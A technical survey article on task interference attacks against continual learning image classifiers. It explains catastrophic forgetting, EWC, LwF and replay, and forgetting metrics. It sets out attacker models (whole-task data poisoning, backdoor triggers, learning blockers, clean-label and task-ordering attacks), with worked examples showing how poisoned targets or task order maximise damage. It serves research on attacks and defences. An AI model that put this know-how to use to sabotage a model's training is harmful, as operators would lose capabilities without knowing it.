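# Task interference attacks on continual learning systems

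## Continual learning, forgetting and the attacker who supplies a task

Continual learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on a sequence of datasets and has to keep what it learned from earlier ones while it learns from later ones. Each dataset represents a task, such as recognizing a new set of object classes or recognizing the same classes photographed in different weather. When a neural network trains on a new task, its accuracy on older tasks tends to fall fast and far, a problem called catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. A task interference attack exploits this weakness. Someone who supplies data for one task shapes it so that training on it harms performance on other tasks more than training on unmanipulated data would.

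The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to keep all the data and retrain on it whenever new data arrives. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that practitioners in industry tend to do something similar, periodically retraining the entire network from scratch even though this takes a lot of computation. Sometimes the old data isn't available. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) notes that it may never have been recorded, may belong to someone else, or may be too cumbersome to use again. Privacy rules can also forbid keeping it, and a small device that learns on the spot may not have room to store it.

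In the standard setting, the training algorithm at stage t has free access to the data of task t and none to the data of earlier or later tasks. It inherits the model's current parameters and anything the method deliberately saved, such as a small buffer of old examples or a copy of the old model. Part of the gap between sequential and joint training comes from this restricted access to data, rather than from forgetting or an attack. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split image datasets at random into four chunks, trained a network on them in turn, and kept a frozen copy after every stage so that no learned feature could disappear. The combined copies still gave worse features than a network trained on all the data accumulated so far.

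Early connectionists did not expect forgetting to be severe. As van de Ven and colleagues recount, Hinton and co-workers guessed in 1986 that the many small parameter changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) then trained simple networks on separate sets of data in sequence and saw drastic losses after only a little training on the new set. The forgetting was much worse than in people, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called it "catastrophic". The same network can learn both tasks when their examples are mixed together, so the cause is not a lack of capacity. Interest revived after researchers found the same problem in modern deep networks in 2013.

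In continual learning, stability is a network's ability to retain old tasks, and plasticity is its ability to learn new ones. Freezing all the parameters gives perfect stability but prevents any learning. If the network instead trains freely on each task, it learns well but forgets earlier ones. Every method below compromises between stability and plasticity, and an attacker can target either.

### What the model must answer at test time

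How badly a model forgets depends heavily on what it must do at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three scenarios, which can be illustrated with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The digits are split into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9). The model trains on the pairs in order and is then given an image of a 2.

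In task-incremental learning, the model also receives the pair that the image comes from, 2 and 3, so it only has to choose between those two digits. In domain-incremental learning, it does not receive the pair, but the question is the same for every pair, for instance whether the digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, it does not receive the pair either, and it must identify the digit out of all ten. It must then tell a 2 from a 1, although no stage of training included both. With $X$ for the inputs, $C$ for the set of tasks and $Y$ for the labels within a task, the model learns a mapping $X \times C \to Y$ in the task-incremental scenario, $X \to Y$ in the domain-incremental one and $X \to C \times Y$ in the class-incremental one.

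These examples have sharp boundaries between tasks, as most experiments do. In "task-free" streams, one task gradually changes into the next. This is closer to how data arrives in practice, and it gives an operator no obvious moment to stop and inspect the model.

### Three families of methods

Regularisation-based methods add a penalty to the training loss that discourages the model from drifting away from what earlier tasks rely on. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed at DeepMind. Suppose that training on task A ended with the parameter values $a_1, a_2, \dots$ Training on task B then looks for the values $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that minimise

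$$L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \,(w_i - a_i)^2 .$$

Here $L_B$ is the ordinary loss on task B, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old task relative to the new one, and $F_i$ estimates how much parameter $i$ matters to task A. The estimate comes from the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is roughly the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to a label. A large $F_i$ means that a small change in the parameter would substantially change the model's answers on task A. The penalty therefore holds important parameters close to their old values and lets the rest move more freely. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a parameter 0.2 from its old value adds 0.2 to the loss if $F_i = 10$, but only 0.002 if $F_i = 0.1$. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to all parameters equally, the network retained task A somewhat better than with no penalty,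 but it could not learn task B properly.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF), the method of Li and Hoiem, penalises changes in the model's outputs instead. Before training on the new task, the algorithm runs every new image through the old network and records the probabilities that the network assigns to the old classes. It then trains the model on the same images to give the right answers for the new task while keeping its old-class outputs close to the recorded ones. To compare these outputs, LwF takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results, so that small probabilities count for more. LwF needs no old data, but the new images may represent the old task poorly, as Li and Hoiem acknowledge. Whoever supplies the new images therefore also chooses the inputs on which LwF preserves the old behaviour.

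Replay mixes examples representing earlier tasks into training on the new one, usually by adding the loss on the replayed examples to the loss on the current ones. The replayed examples can be real ones kept in a memory buffer or samples from a second, generative model. Keeping real examples requires storage and permission to retain the data. Generating them avoids both requirements, but a generator good enough for complex images is hard to train, especially when it must also learn in sequence. Results from Hess and colleagues suggest that, besides preventing forgetting, replay restores some of the benefit of training on old and new data together. Replay also overlaps with regularisation, because the old network often labels the generated examples, which makes replay equivalent to LwF with better-chosen images.

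Parameter isolation gives each task its own parameters, which later training cannot change. The extreme version trains a separate network for every task, which prevents forgetting entirely. Milder versions activate a different subset of units for each task, or add new units and leave the old ones unchanged, as Progressive Neural Networks do, so the model grows with every task. All of these methods need the task identity of an input, either given or inferred, to select the right parameters. They therefore fit the task-incremental scenario easily but need additional components for the other two.

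Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) tested representative methods from each family on the digit pairs, using similar networks and 20 random seeds. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over all five tasks. Stored replay kept 100 of the about 6,000 examples of each digit.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
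| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Stored replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Generated replay | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Joint training on all data | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A network that classifies only the newest pair correctly scores 20%, so EWC's class-incremental result means it preserves almost nothing of the earlier pairs. An attacker who wanted to erase the first pair would have almost nothing left to erase. On a harder dataset, 100 classes of small photographs split into ten tasks, generated replay also collapses in the class-incremental scenario, reaching 9.7% compared with 37.6% for stored replay and 49.8% for joint training. Claims about the strength of an attack or a defence therefore depend heavily on the method, scenario and dataset used in the experiment.

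### Measuring what a model has lost

Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy on test data of task $j$ after the model has trained on tasks 1 to $i$. The forgetting of task $j$ by the end of a sequence of $T$ tasks is $R_{j,j} - R_{T,j}$, the fall since the model learned it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, average these changes, with the sign turned round, into backward transfer:

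$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \left( R_{T,i} - R_{i,i} \right).$$

BWT excludes the last task because no later task can change the model's accuracy on it. Suppose a model learns three tasks. Its accuracy on task 1 is 95% right after learning it, 85% after task 2 and 70% after task 3. Its accuracy on task 2 falls from 90% to 85%, and its accuracy on task 3 is 92%. The changes are −25 and −5 points, so BWT, their average, is −15 points. The final average accuracy over all three tasks is 82.3%. BWT can also be positive, when a later task improves accuracy on an earlier one, though this is hard to achieve in practice.

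Other papers compute related quantities differently, so their figures are not interchangeable. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) measures forgetting from the best accuracy a task ever reached. In its example, accuracy on the first task goes from 70% to 80%, then to 60% and 50%. This counts as 30 points of forgetting, whereas measuring from the starting value gives 20. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a paper on classifying malicious code, averages the change over every later stage instead of using only the final one, which would turn the −15 above into −13.3. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reverses the sign and reports "negative backward transfer", where lower is better and the same model would score +15. The following sections use BWT as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined it.

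All these measures can mislead, because a model that never learned a task cannot forget it. If training on task 2 in the example failed outright, the model would guess between two digits and score 50% both right after training and at the end. The accuracy lost on task 2 would then be zero and BWT would rise from −15 to −12.5, which looks like an improvement, but average accuracy would drop from 82.3% to 70.7%. Real results show the same pattern. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a separate, very small network on each of 20 rotated-digit tasks, with one pass through the data, and measured a BWT of zero and an average accuracy of 56%. Their own method, which uses stored examples to block updates that would raise the loss on old tasks, reached 86% with a BWT of +5 points.

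Average accuracy can also mislead on its own. A model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with those figures swapped, even though the two have opposite faults. Chaudhry and colleagues measure failure to learn directly. They call it intransigence and define it as the accuracy a reference model reaches on the new task when trained on all the data so far, minus the accuracy the continual learner reaches right after training on that task. If the reference model scored 97% on task 2 above, the failed learner's intransigence would be 47 points. This measure matters for attacks because data that stops a model from learning later tasks can leave BWT flat or even improve it.

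### The attacker

Continual learning methods came out of research that assumed honest data. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (Umer, Dawson and Polikar, 2020) dropped that assumption and attacked EWC on digit tasks. Its attack is the earliest in the comparison in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025). Further attacks followed from 2022 on. Attackers in this literature differ in goal, knowledge and reach.

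The simplest goal is to erase what the model has learned, so that after training on the attacker's data it does worse on ordinary inputs from earlier tasks. An attack is targeted if it aims at one chosen earlier task and indiscriminate if it aims at all of them. (The wider poisoning literature usually applies "targeted" to chosen inputs, not tasks.) Another goal is to replace a right answer with one the attacker chooses, often through a backdoor, a learned rule that takes effect only when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The 2020 attack is of this second kind, despite its title, since the first task's accuracy on images without the trigger stayed at about 98%. Umer and colleagues also noticed that methods like EWC protect a false rule from being forgotten just as they protect a true one.

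An attacker can also supply data to try to block later learning, so that the model fails on tasks it has not yet learned. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, call such data "learning blockers" and believe they are the first to study attacks on plasticity. That seems mistaken, since Pawlak and colleagues had measured damage to later tasks the year before, although they did not target a particular task.

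Knowledge covers the model's parameters, the continual learning method, the data of old tasks and the data of future ones. An attacker with the parameters can compute exactly which inputs would push the model in a harmful direction. Without them, a substitute model may do, and Kluss and Bunzel suppose that an attacker could build one by querying the original. Knowledge of future data sounds far-fetched, but they argue that data for coming stages may already exist somewhere before training uses it. Their attacks need the data of at least one stage and a label from another, and four of the six also need the model and the method. Pawlak and colleagues grant their attacker none of this, only the data of the current task. By their count, four of six earlier attacks assumed access to the model, four assumed access to the data of several tasks, and all six worked in the task-incremental scenario,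 where the model is told which task it faces. (They put the 2020 attack in the several-tasks group, which is a little harsh, as one version of it poisons a single task.)

Reach is how much of the training data the attacker controls: part of one task, a whole task, or many tasks. In the 2020 experiments the attacker altered 1% of a task's training images. Control of an entire task is a more plausible assumption in continual learning than in ordinary training, where a single supplier rarely provides most of a large dataset. A continual learner takes its data in stages, and one supplier may well provide all the data for a small stage. Pawlak and colleagues describe an operator who buys data from several providers, one of which is hostile but doesn't know when its data will enter training. Kluss and Bunzel also describe a malicious employee, an intruder on a database server and an outside contractor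 who runs the training. Some attackers can change the labels in the data they control. Others carry out a clean-label attack, altering the inputs but leaving the labels correct, so a person who checks the labels finds nothing wrong. A backdoor attack also requires access to the inputs at test time, because somebody has to add the trigger to them.

### Neighbouring problems

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The model's parameters don't change, and it still handles the unaltered input correctly. An erasing attack instead changes the parameters during training, so that the model gives wrong outputs for unaltered inputs from an old task. A backdoor attack alters both the training data and the test input.

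Task interference attacks are a kind of data poisoning, the manipulation of training data to damage a model. When a model learns tasks in sequence, an attacker can poison a whole task, which breaks the assumption behind most standard defences that poison makes up a small fraction of the data. The harm also spreads to tasks whose data the attacker never touched. Pawlak and colleagues corrupted the same part of an image dataset once inside a joint training set and once as a single stage of a sequence. Accuracy on the other classes held up in joint training but fell in the sequence, both for classes that came before the poisoned stage and for those that came after. Their explanation is that joint training shows the model clean and poisoned classes at the same time, so the clean data keeps correcting it.

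Deliberate unlearning can look much like an attack inside the network, since both use training to remove an ability the model had. In unlearning, the operator chooses what the model should lose, for instance because a person has withdrawn consent to the use of their data, and checks that the rest survives. In an attack, the attacker makes that choice against the operator's wishes, and the operator may not know the ability is gone.

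Ordinary forgetting is the hardest thing to tell apart from an attack. It happens without an attacker and varies widely with the training recipe. On the rotated digits of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, an unprotected network trained on clean data had a BWT of −8 points after one pass through each task's data and −40 after five. A drop in accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence of an attack. A fair comparison requires training the same learner on the same sequence again, with a clean version of the attacker's task. If task 1 in the earlier example would have ended at 80% after a clean third task but ends at 70% after a poisoned one, the attack accounts for 10 of the 25 points lost.

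## How training on a new task changes an old one

Training on a new task changes a model's parameters. The harm to an old task depends on both the size and the direction of the change. A small change in one direction can ruin performance on the old task even when a larger change in another direction would not affect it.

### The cost of a move

Suppose training on task A ended at the parameter values $w$, and training on task B then changed them by $d$. A second-order Taylor expansion approximates the change in A's loss $L_A$:

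$$L_A(w+d) - L_A(w) \;\approx\; g\cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top H d .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of A's loss at $w$, its slope in each parameter. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends upward along each direction. After good training $g$ is close to zero, since otherwise training could have lowered the loss further. The second term remains, so the harm comes from movement along directions of high curvature. Doubling the length of a move roughly quadruples the harm.

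*PLATE* (2026), a paper on adapting pretrained models, gives a worst-case bound: a weight change of length $\rho$ can raise the old loss by at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\rho^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of that loss in any direction. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) derived a similar bound and noted that if the change is spread evenly over all directions, the sum of the curvatures should predict forgetting better than the largest one. An attacker would want a task that raises the old loss closer to the worst case than an ordinary task does.

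Flat minima should therefore protect old tasks, and some evidence suggests they do. In experiments with language models, *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) found that curvature after the first task accounted for 85% of the variance in later forgetting. But forgetting also depends on $d$. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) points out that forgetting varies a lot with the choice of second task even when the first task's minimum stays the same. An attacker who supplies only the second task can influence $d$ but not $H$.

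The expansion becomes exact in one common setting. In the single-author preprint *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, Störk (2026) considers a network whose feature layers stay frozen while only a linear output layer trains. If the loss is half the squared error and the model fits the first task, A, perfectly, forgetting equals $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top \Sigma_A d$. Here $\Sigma_A$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over A's inputs, and $\phi$ is the network's feature vector for an input. Changing the weights in a direction that A's features never use therefore causes no forgetting. In 160 random pairs of simulated tasks, the formula matched the measured forgetting to machine precision. On five tasks of two digits each, the correlation between predicted and measured forgetting was 0.999.

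In those digit tasks, each pair of classes used about 2 of the 300 feature directions. If the curvature were equal in those two and zero in the rest, a move along one of them would do 150 times as much harm as a random move of the same length.

When the whole network trains, the features change along with the output layer and the prediction gets worse. Störk measured correlations of 0.93 to 0.95 in shallow networks at low to moderate learning rates, but only about 0.2 to 0.4 in deeper ones. Averaging the curvature along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones brought the correlation back to 1.00. This confirms the algebra but is little use as a forecast, because it requires the final parameters and A's data, which are enough to measure A's loss directly. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a language model may also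 move the parameters so far that terms beyond the second order dominate.

The formula also describes loss, whereas BWT measures accuracy. Accuracy only falls once some inputs get a different top-scoring class, so an old task's loss can rise for a while before BWT changes.

### A two-weight illustration

In a hypothetical example, a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its loss is the squared error. The old task has a single input, (1, 0), with target 1, and the model has solved it with the weights (1, 0). The true weights, which generate all honest targets, are (1, 2). The model could not learn the second weight from the old task because the input's second coordinate is 0.

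The new task also has a single input, of length 1, and many pairs of weights would fit it. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that gradient descent on such a problem ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. Training therefore changes the weights by the smallest amount that fits the new target.

In this example, the new input is at 45° to the old one, at about (0.71, 0.71). Its honest target is 2.12, but the current weights predict 0.71. The smallest weight change that makes the prediction match the target is (1, 1), which takes the weights to (2, 1). The model now predicts 2 instead of 1 on the old input, so the old loss rises from 0 to 1. The expansion also gives an increase of 1, because the old task's curvature is 2 along the first weight and 0 along the second, and half of 2 times 1² is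 1.

When the angle between the old and new inputs is 0°, the inputs are the same and the model already predicts the new one correctly, so training changes no weights. At 90°, training changes only the second weight, which the old task doesn't use. The old task's loss stays at 0 in both cases.

If an attacker raises the new target by 1, the old loss at 45° becomes about 2.9. The table also gives the old loss at other angles. In the last column, the model starts with the true weights (1, 2), so only the false target causes them to change.

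| Angle between the inputs | Honest target | Target raised by 1 | Target raised by 1, starting from the true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 45° | 1 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 1.9 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the new label is honest, the harm to the old task depends on the size of the model's error on the new input and on how much of the correction falls on the weight that the old task uses. The error is zero at 0° and none of the correction falls on that weight at 90°, so the harm peaks at 45°. A false label creates an error at every angle, including 0°, so its harm depends only on how much of the correction falls on that weight, and is greatest when the inputs coincide. The middle column combines the two effects and peaks at about 36°. If the attacker raises the target by 10 instead of 1, the false label dominates and the peak moves to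 about 11°.

The sign of the attacker's change to the target also matters. At 45°, lowering the target by 1 leaves the old loss at only 0.09, because the false label cancels most of the drift that honest training would cause. An attacker who doesn't know which way the honest task would push the model can therefore protect the old task by accident. At 0°, honest training causes no drift, so raising or lowering the target by the same amount does equal harm.

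Evron and colleagues prove the honest half of this for linear models of any size: after one pass through two tasks, intermediate angles cause the most forgetting. (If the two tasks keep alternating, nearly aligned ones become the worst.)

### What elastic weight consolidation keeps of the curvature

EWC's penalty is the second term of the expansion, with $H$ replaced by the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which has one number per parameter. The full Fisher matrix approximates $H$ when the model fits the data well.

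In the two-weight example the Hessian is diagonal, so EWC's penalty is exact if its importance values equal the curvature. It penalizes changes to the first weight but not to the second. The model therefore learns the honest task at 45° by changing only the second weight, which brings it to the true weights (1, 2) and keeps the old loss at 0. With the raised target it ends at (1, 3.41), where the second weight is wrong but the old loss is still 0. At 0° the penalty can't fully protect the old task, because the old and false targets require different values of the first weight. With $\lambda = 1$ that weight settles at 1.5, halfway between those values, and the old loss rises to 0.25.

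Störk's analysis makes the same distinction for the general case. A model can learn a new task without harming the old one if it can reach a solution by moving its weights along directions that the old task doesn't use. If the tasks conflict along a direction they share, no single set of weights satisfies both, and the choice of method only determines which task the model does badly on. In one of his simulations with conflicting targets, unprotected training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. A method that blocked all movement along the old task's directions kept that loss at practically zero but left an error of exactly 13.94 on the new task. An operator might accept either outcome if the data is clean, but would prefer the second if the new task is poisoned, because the model then fails to learn it.

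Keeping only the diagonal ignores interactions between parameters. Suppose the old input were (0.71, 0.71) rather than (1, 0), so that the old prediction depended only on the sum of the two weights. Raising both weights by 1 would then raise the old loss by 2, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 would leave it unchanged. EWC's penalty, at $\lambda = 1$, is 1 for either change, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. More generally, if the old prediction depends equally on $n$ weights, EWC underestimates by a factor of $n$ how much the old loss rises when they all shift by the same amount.

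A Fisher entry is an average of squares, so it also can't represent negative curvature, where the old loss bends downward. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) found negative curvature at old-task solutions in all four settings it tested. The most negative curvature was between 5% and 14% of the largest curvature in magnitude. EWC also computes its importance values only once, at the end of the old task, so they don't reflect how the curvature changes as later training moves the parameters.

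The same study tested how well the EWC penalty tracks actual damage to old tasks in sequences of five tasks. In its slow-forgetting scenario, where a perfect signal would score 1, the penalty accumulated since the old task ended scored 0.26 on MNIST digits, −0.02 on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and 0.22 on features of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). An estimate from a stored Taylor expansion did slightly better, at 0.35, 0.03 and 0.26. Counting only growth during the new task improved both signals. Even so, a low EWC penalty is weak evidence that an old task is undamaged.

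EWC can reduce forgetting even with a poor estimate. On digits in five rotations, Störk's unprotected model lost 16.3 points of accuracy on earlier tasks, while EWC lost 4.5. A method that protects whole directions instead of single parameters lost none, but its average accuracy was 68.4%, compared with EWC's 72.7%, because it also blocked useful changes. On a stream of photographs where every task used the same 20 broad labels, EWC restricted the model so much that it scored 66.2%, compared with 74.2% for unprotected training.

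### How similar the tasks are

In the two-weight example, similarity is the angle between two inputs. In a deep network, the counterpart is the overlap between the features the network computes for the two tasks, which may not match how similar the tasks look to a person.

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports two results that seem to conflict. In the first experiment, networks learned to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, either two animals or two vehicles, and then learned a second pair. They forgot less when the second pair was of the same kind as the first. In the second experiment, networks learned four classes, two animals and two vehicles, before learning a new pair. This time they forgot more about the old classes of the same kind as the new pair than about the other old classes.

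Their explanation is that training on animals alone does not push the network to represent animals and vehicles differently. All the tasks then overlap heavily, and the slightly less similar one causes more forgetting. Training on both kinds together separates them in feature space, so a task of the other kind barely affects the old classes. To test this, they blended the images and labels of a dissimilar second task with those of the first in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

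They also derived that, in a network with frozen features, one step of training changes the output on an old input by at most the learning rate times the input's feature overlap with the new data times the size of the new task's error signal. In the two-weight example, the overlap is the cosine of the angle and the error signal is twice its sine, so their product is largest at 45°.

Not every result fits this pattern. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) studied small networks that learn to imitate two other networks in turn, varying the similarity of the features and of the output weights separately. Intermediate similarity was usually worst, but very similar output weights made forgetting faster. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cites earlier theory suggesting that forgetting is more severe for dissimilar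 tasks. "Similarity" covers several quantities, and there is probably no single ranking of tasks from safe to dangerous.

The evidence on contradictory targets is simpler but mostly theoretical. Störk varied the overlap between two simulated tasks with conflicting targets and found that harm to the old task rose linearly from 0 with no overlap to 2.0 with full overlap. Even the best compromise between the tasks left a total loss of half that amount.

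Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, using a toy model in which they know every feature in advance. They derive that forgetting is worst when a new task activates the old task's features but needs them to count in the opposite direction. An attacker would create this case by giving wrong labels to inputs that resemble the old task. The researchers simulated a milder case, in which the old features were active but irrelevant to the new task, and this already caused far more forgetting than tasks with separate features. But when they added layers to the model, it forgot even when the tasks shared no features.

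### Lost knowledge and unreachable knowledge

Accuracy on an old task can fall after training on a new one even when the network retains the old knowledge. In a classifier, most layers turn an image into features, and a final output layer turns the features into class scores. Training on a new task can overwrite the output layer but leave the features usable. It can also shift the features so that they still contain the information needed for the old task, but the old output layer can no longer use it. Or it can destroy that information. Two tests distinguish these cases.

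| What happened | Put the saved old output layer back | Train a new output layer on old data |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer overwritten | accuracy recovers | accuracy recovers |
| Features shifted, information intact | accuracy stays low | accuracy recovers |
| Information destroyed | accuracy stays low | accuracy stays low |

The second test is a form of linear probing, in which researchers freeze the network and train a linear classifier, called a probe, on its features. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines "representation forgetting" as the drop in the probe's accuracy on the old task between two points in the network's training, with a new probe trained at each point. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call this drop deep forgetting and use shallow forgetting for the drop in the network's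 own accuracy.

Ramasesh and colleagues had run a broader version of the probe. They trained three types of image network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. They then fitted a linear classifier for the first task to the finished network's internal activations, and did the same with an untrained network as a control. The table gives first-task accuracy in per cent.

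| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After the second task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Linear classifier on the network's activations | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Linear classifier on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The linear classifier recovered 83% of the lost accuracy in DenseNet and over 90% in the other two networks. The second task trained a different output layer, so the damage must have come from changes in the layers below. The researchers traced most of it to the layers nearest the output. Resetting those layers to their earlier values restored much of the first task's accuracy, while resetting the same number of early layers did little.

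These figures may overstate how much the network remembered. The classifier could draw on every layer, and after forgetting it put more weight on the early ones, which tend to hold general visual features. It also trained on first-task data, so it may have learned part of the task from that data. The untrained network shows that random features aren't enough. A better control would be a network trained only on the second task, because its general features might also support a good classifier.

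Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, used a stricter test of whether a network retains information about an old task. They used images from the old task to fit a linear map from the network's current features back to its earlier ones, then applied a classifier trained before the new task. Because that classifier stays fixed, it succeeds only if the map returns the old information to its original place in the feature space. On CIFAR-10 and a larger set of photographs, the map restored most of the lost accuracy. Recovery was complete only under Learning without Forgetting (LwF), so with the other methods some information had either disappeared or become impossible to read linearly.

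Filus and colleagues also broke the features down into recurring patterns, such as a texture or a shape, and checked whether each remained detectable. They counted a pattern as lost only if a classifier failed to detect it at all, and by this lenient criterion none were lost. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first task fell by 26.3 points with EWC and by 26.4 with no protection, yet the old patterns were considerably easier to detect with EWC. The accuracy drops are hard to compare, though, because the EWC network had scored only 72.3% on the first task, compared with 93.3% for the unprotected one. Other training settings probably explain that gap, since EWC's penalty isn't active during the first task.

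Masip and colleagues recovered less of the lost accuracy. They trained a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and estimated where each old feature had moved. They then built an output layer that read the features at their new positions, weighted by their original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others, so they concluded that the features had mostly faded rather than moved. This conflicts with the other experiments less than it seems to, because they didn't train their output layer on any data, and a trained one could amplify a weak signal or find other useful features. According to their analysis, fading makes a feature harder to read only if it overlaps with others. They call the results preliminary.

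The balance between lost and unreachable knowledge also depends on the output layer, the size of the replay buffer and pretraining. Lanzillotta and colleagues found a wide gap between deep and shallow forgetting when all tasks share one output layer, and a much smaller gap when each task has its own. With a shared layer, a small replay buffer was enough to keep the old classes separable in the features, but the network still misclassified them. Only a very large buffer closed the gap. Networks pretrained on other data showed almost no deep forgetting, even with minimal replay.

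Without replay, a network can slowly lose what remains of an old task. Soon after training on a new task began, the average features of old classes had almost no component along the directions that the current classes occupied, just like those of classes the network had never seen. The old signal remained only in unused directions, where it is gradually reduced by weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at every step. In the theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues, each step multiplies the average signal by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ here is the weight decay strength. With the plausible values 0.1 and 0.0005, the signal would halve about every 14,000 steps. Knowledge that is only unreachable just after an attack may therefore be gone if the operator keeps training for long enough before noticing.

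Quick relearning is a third test. Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks for 90 epochs (passes through the data) on one task, 90 on another and 90 on the first again. Accuracy on the first task recovered soon after its data returned. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) found a similar effect across ten tasks, with each return to a task requiring less retraining. Relearning is weaker evidence than the other two tests, because it changes the whole network and a network can learn fast for reasons other than memory. In Ramasesh and colleagues' experiment, the interrupted ResNet ended up better at the first task than one that had trained on it for all 270 epochs. The second task must have taught it something useful for the first, which would also have sped up the relearning. A fair test would compare the relearning network with one that had trained on the second task but never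 on the first.

All three tests need labelled examples from the old task, which the operator of a continual learner may not have kept. A handful of stored examples can be enough to detect that performance on the old task has dropped, but may not be enough to restore it. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that many class boundaries fit a small buffer of examples perfectly, and that most of these boundaries are wrong for the old task as a whole.

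## When the order of tasks does the harm

A sequence of tasks can cause severe forgetting even when every task is clean. In an ordering attack, the attacker controls when each task or batch reaches the model, but doesn't add, remove or alter any data. Inspecting the datasets one by one will therefore find nothing wrong. Rerunning the sequence with a clean version of the attacker's task doesn't help either, because every task is already clean. The right baseline is the same data in another order, ideally a random one.

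An attack that repeats some genuine examples and leaves out others is a borderline case. It changes the mix of examples the model learns from, so the harm no longer comes from order alone.

### Two tasks that alternate

In the two-weight example, training on an honest task at 45° to the old one raised the old task's loss from 0 to 1. Suppose the model now alternates between the two tasks, starting with the old one.

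| Visit to the new task | Weights before | Weights after | Old task's loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.25 |
| 3 | (1, 1.5) | (1.25, 1.75) | 0.0625 |

Each cycle through the two tasks cuts the loss to a quarter of its previous value, so repetition gradually undoes the damage that training on one task does to the other. The true weights (1, 2) solve both tasks, and training always moves the model to the nearest solution of the current task, which never takes it further from the true weights.

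When the inputs are at an angle $\theta$ to each other, the loss on the old task after the $n$th visit is $4\sin^2\theta\,\cos^{4n-2}\theta$. At 10°, the loss is only 0.117 after the first visit, but it is still 0.110 after the second and 0.103 after the third. By the third visit, it is higher than the loss at 45°, because each step corrects so little when the inputs are nearly aligned.

### Small steps to a harmless task

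An attacker who wants lasting damage should therefore keep introducing new tasks instead of returning to old ones. The same two-weight model can be given ten tasks with honest targets and inputs at 0°, 10°, 20° and so on up to 90°. If it learns them in that order, its loss on the first task ends at 3.04. If it learns the 90° task right after the 0° task, it reaches the true weights and already solves the other eight, so their order doesn't matter and the loss on all ten is 0.

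The harm depends on how many equal steps the sequence takes to get from 0° to 90°:

| Steps from 0° to 90° | Final loss on the first task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.69 |
| 9 | 3.04 |
| 90 | 3.89 |

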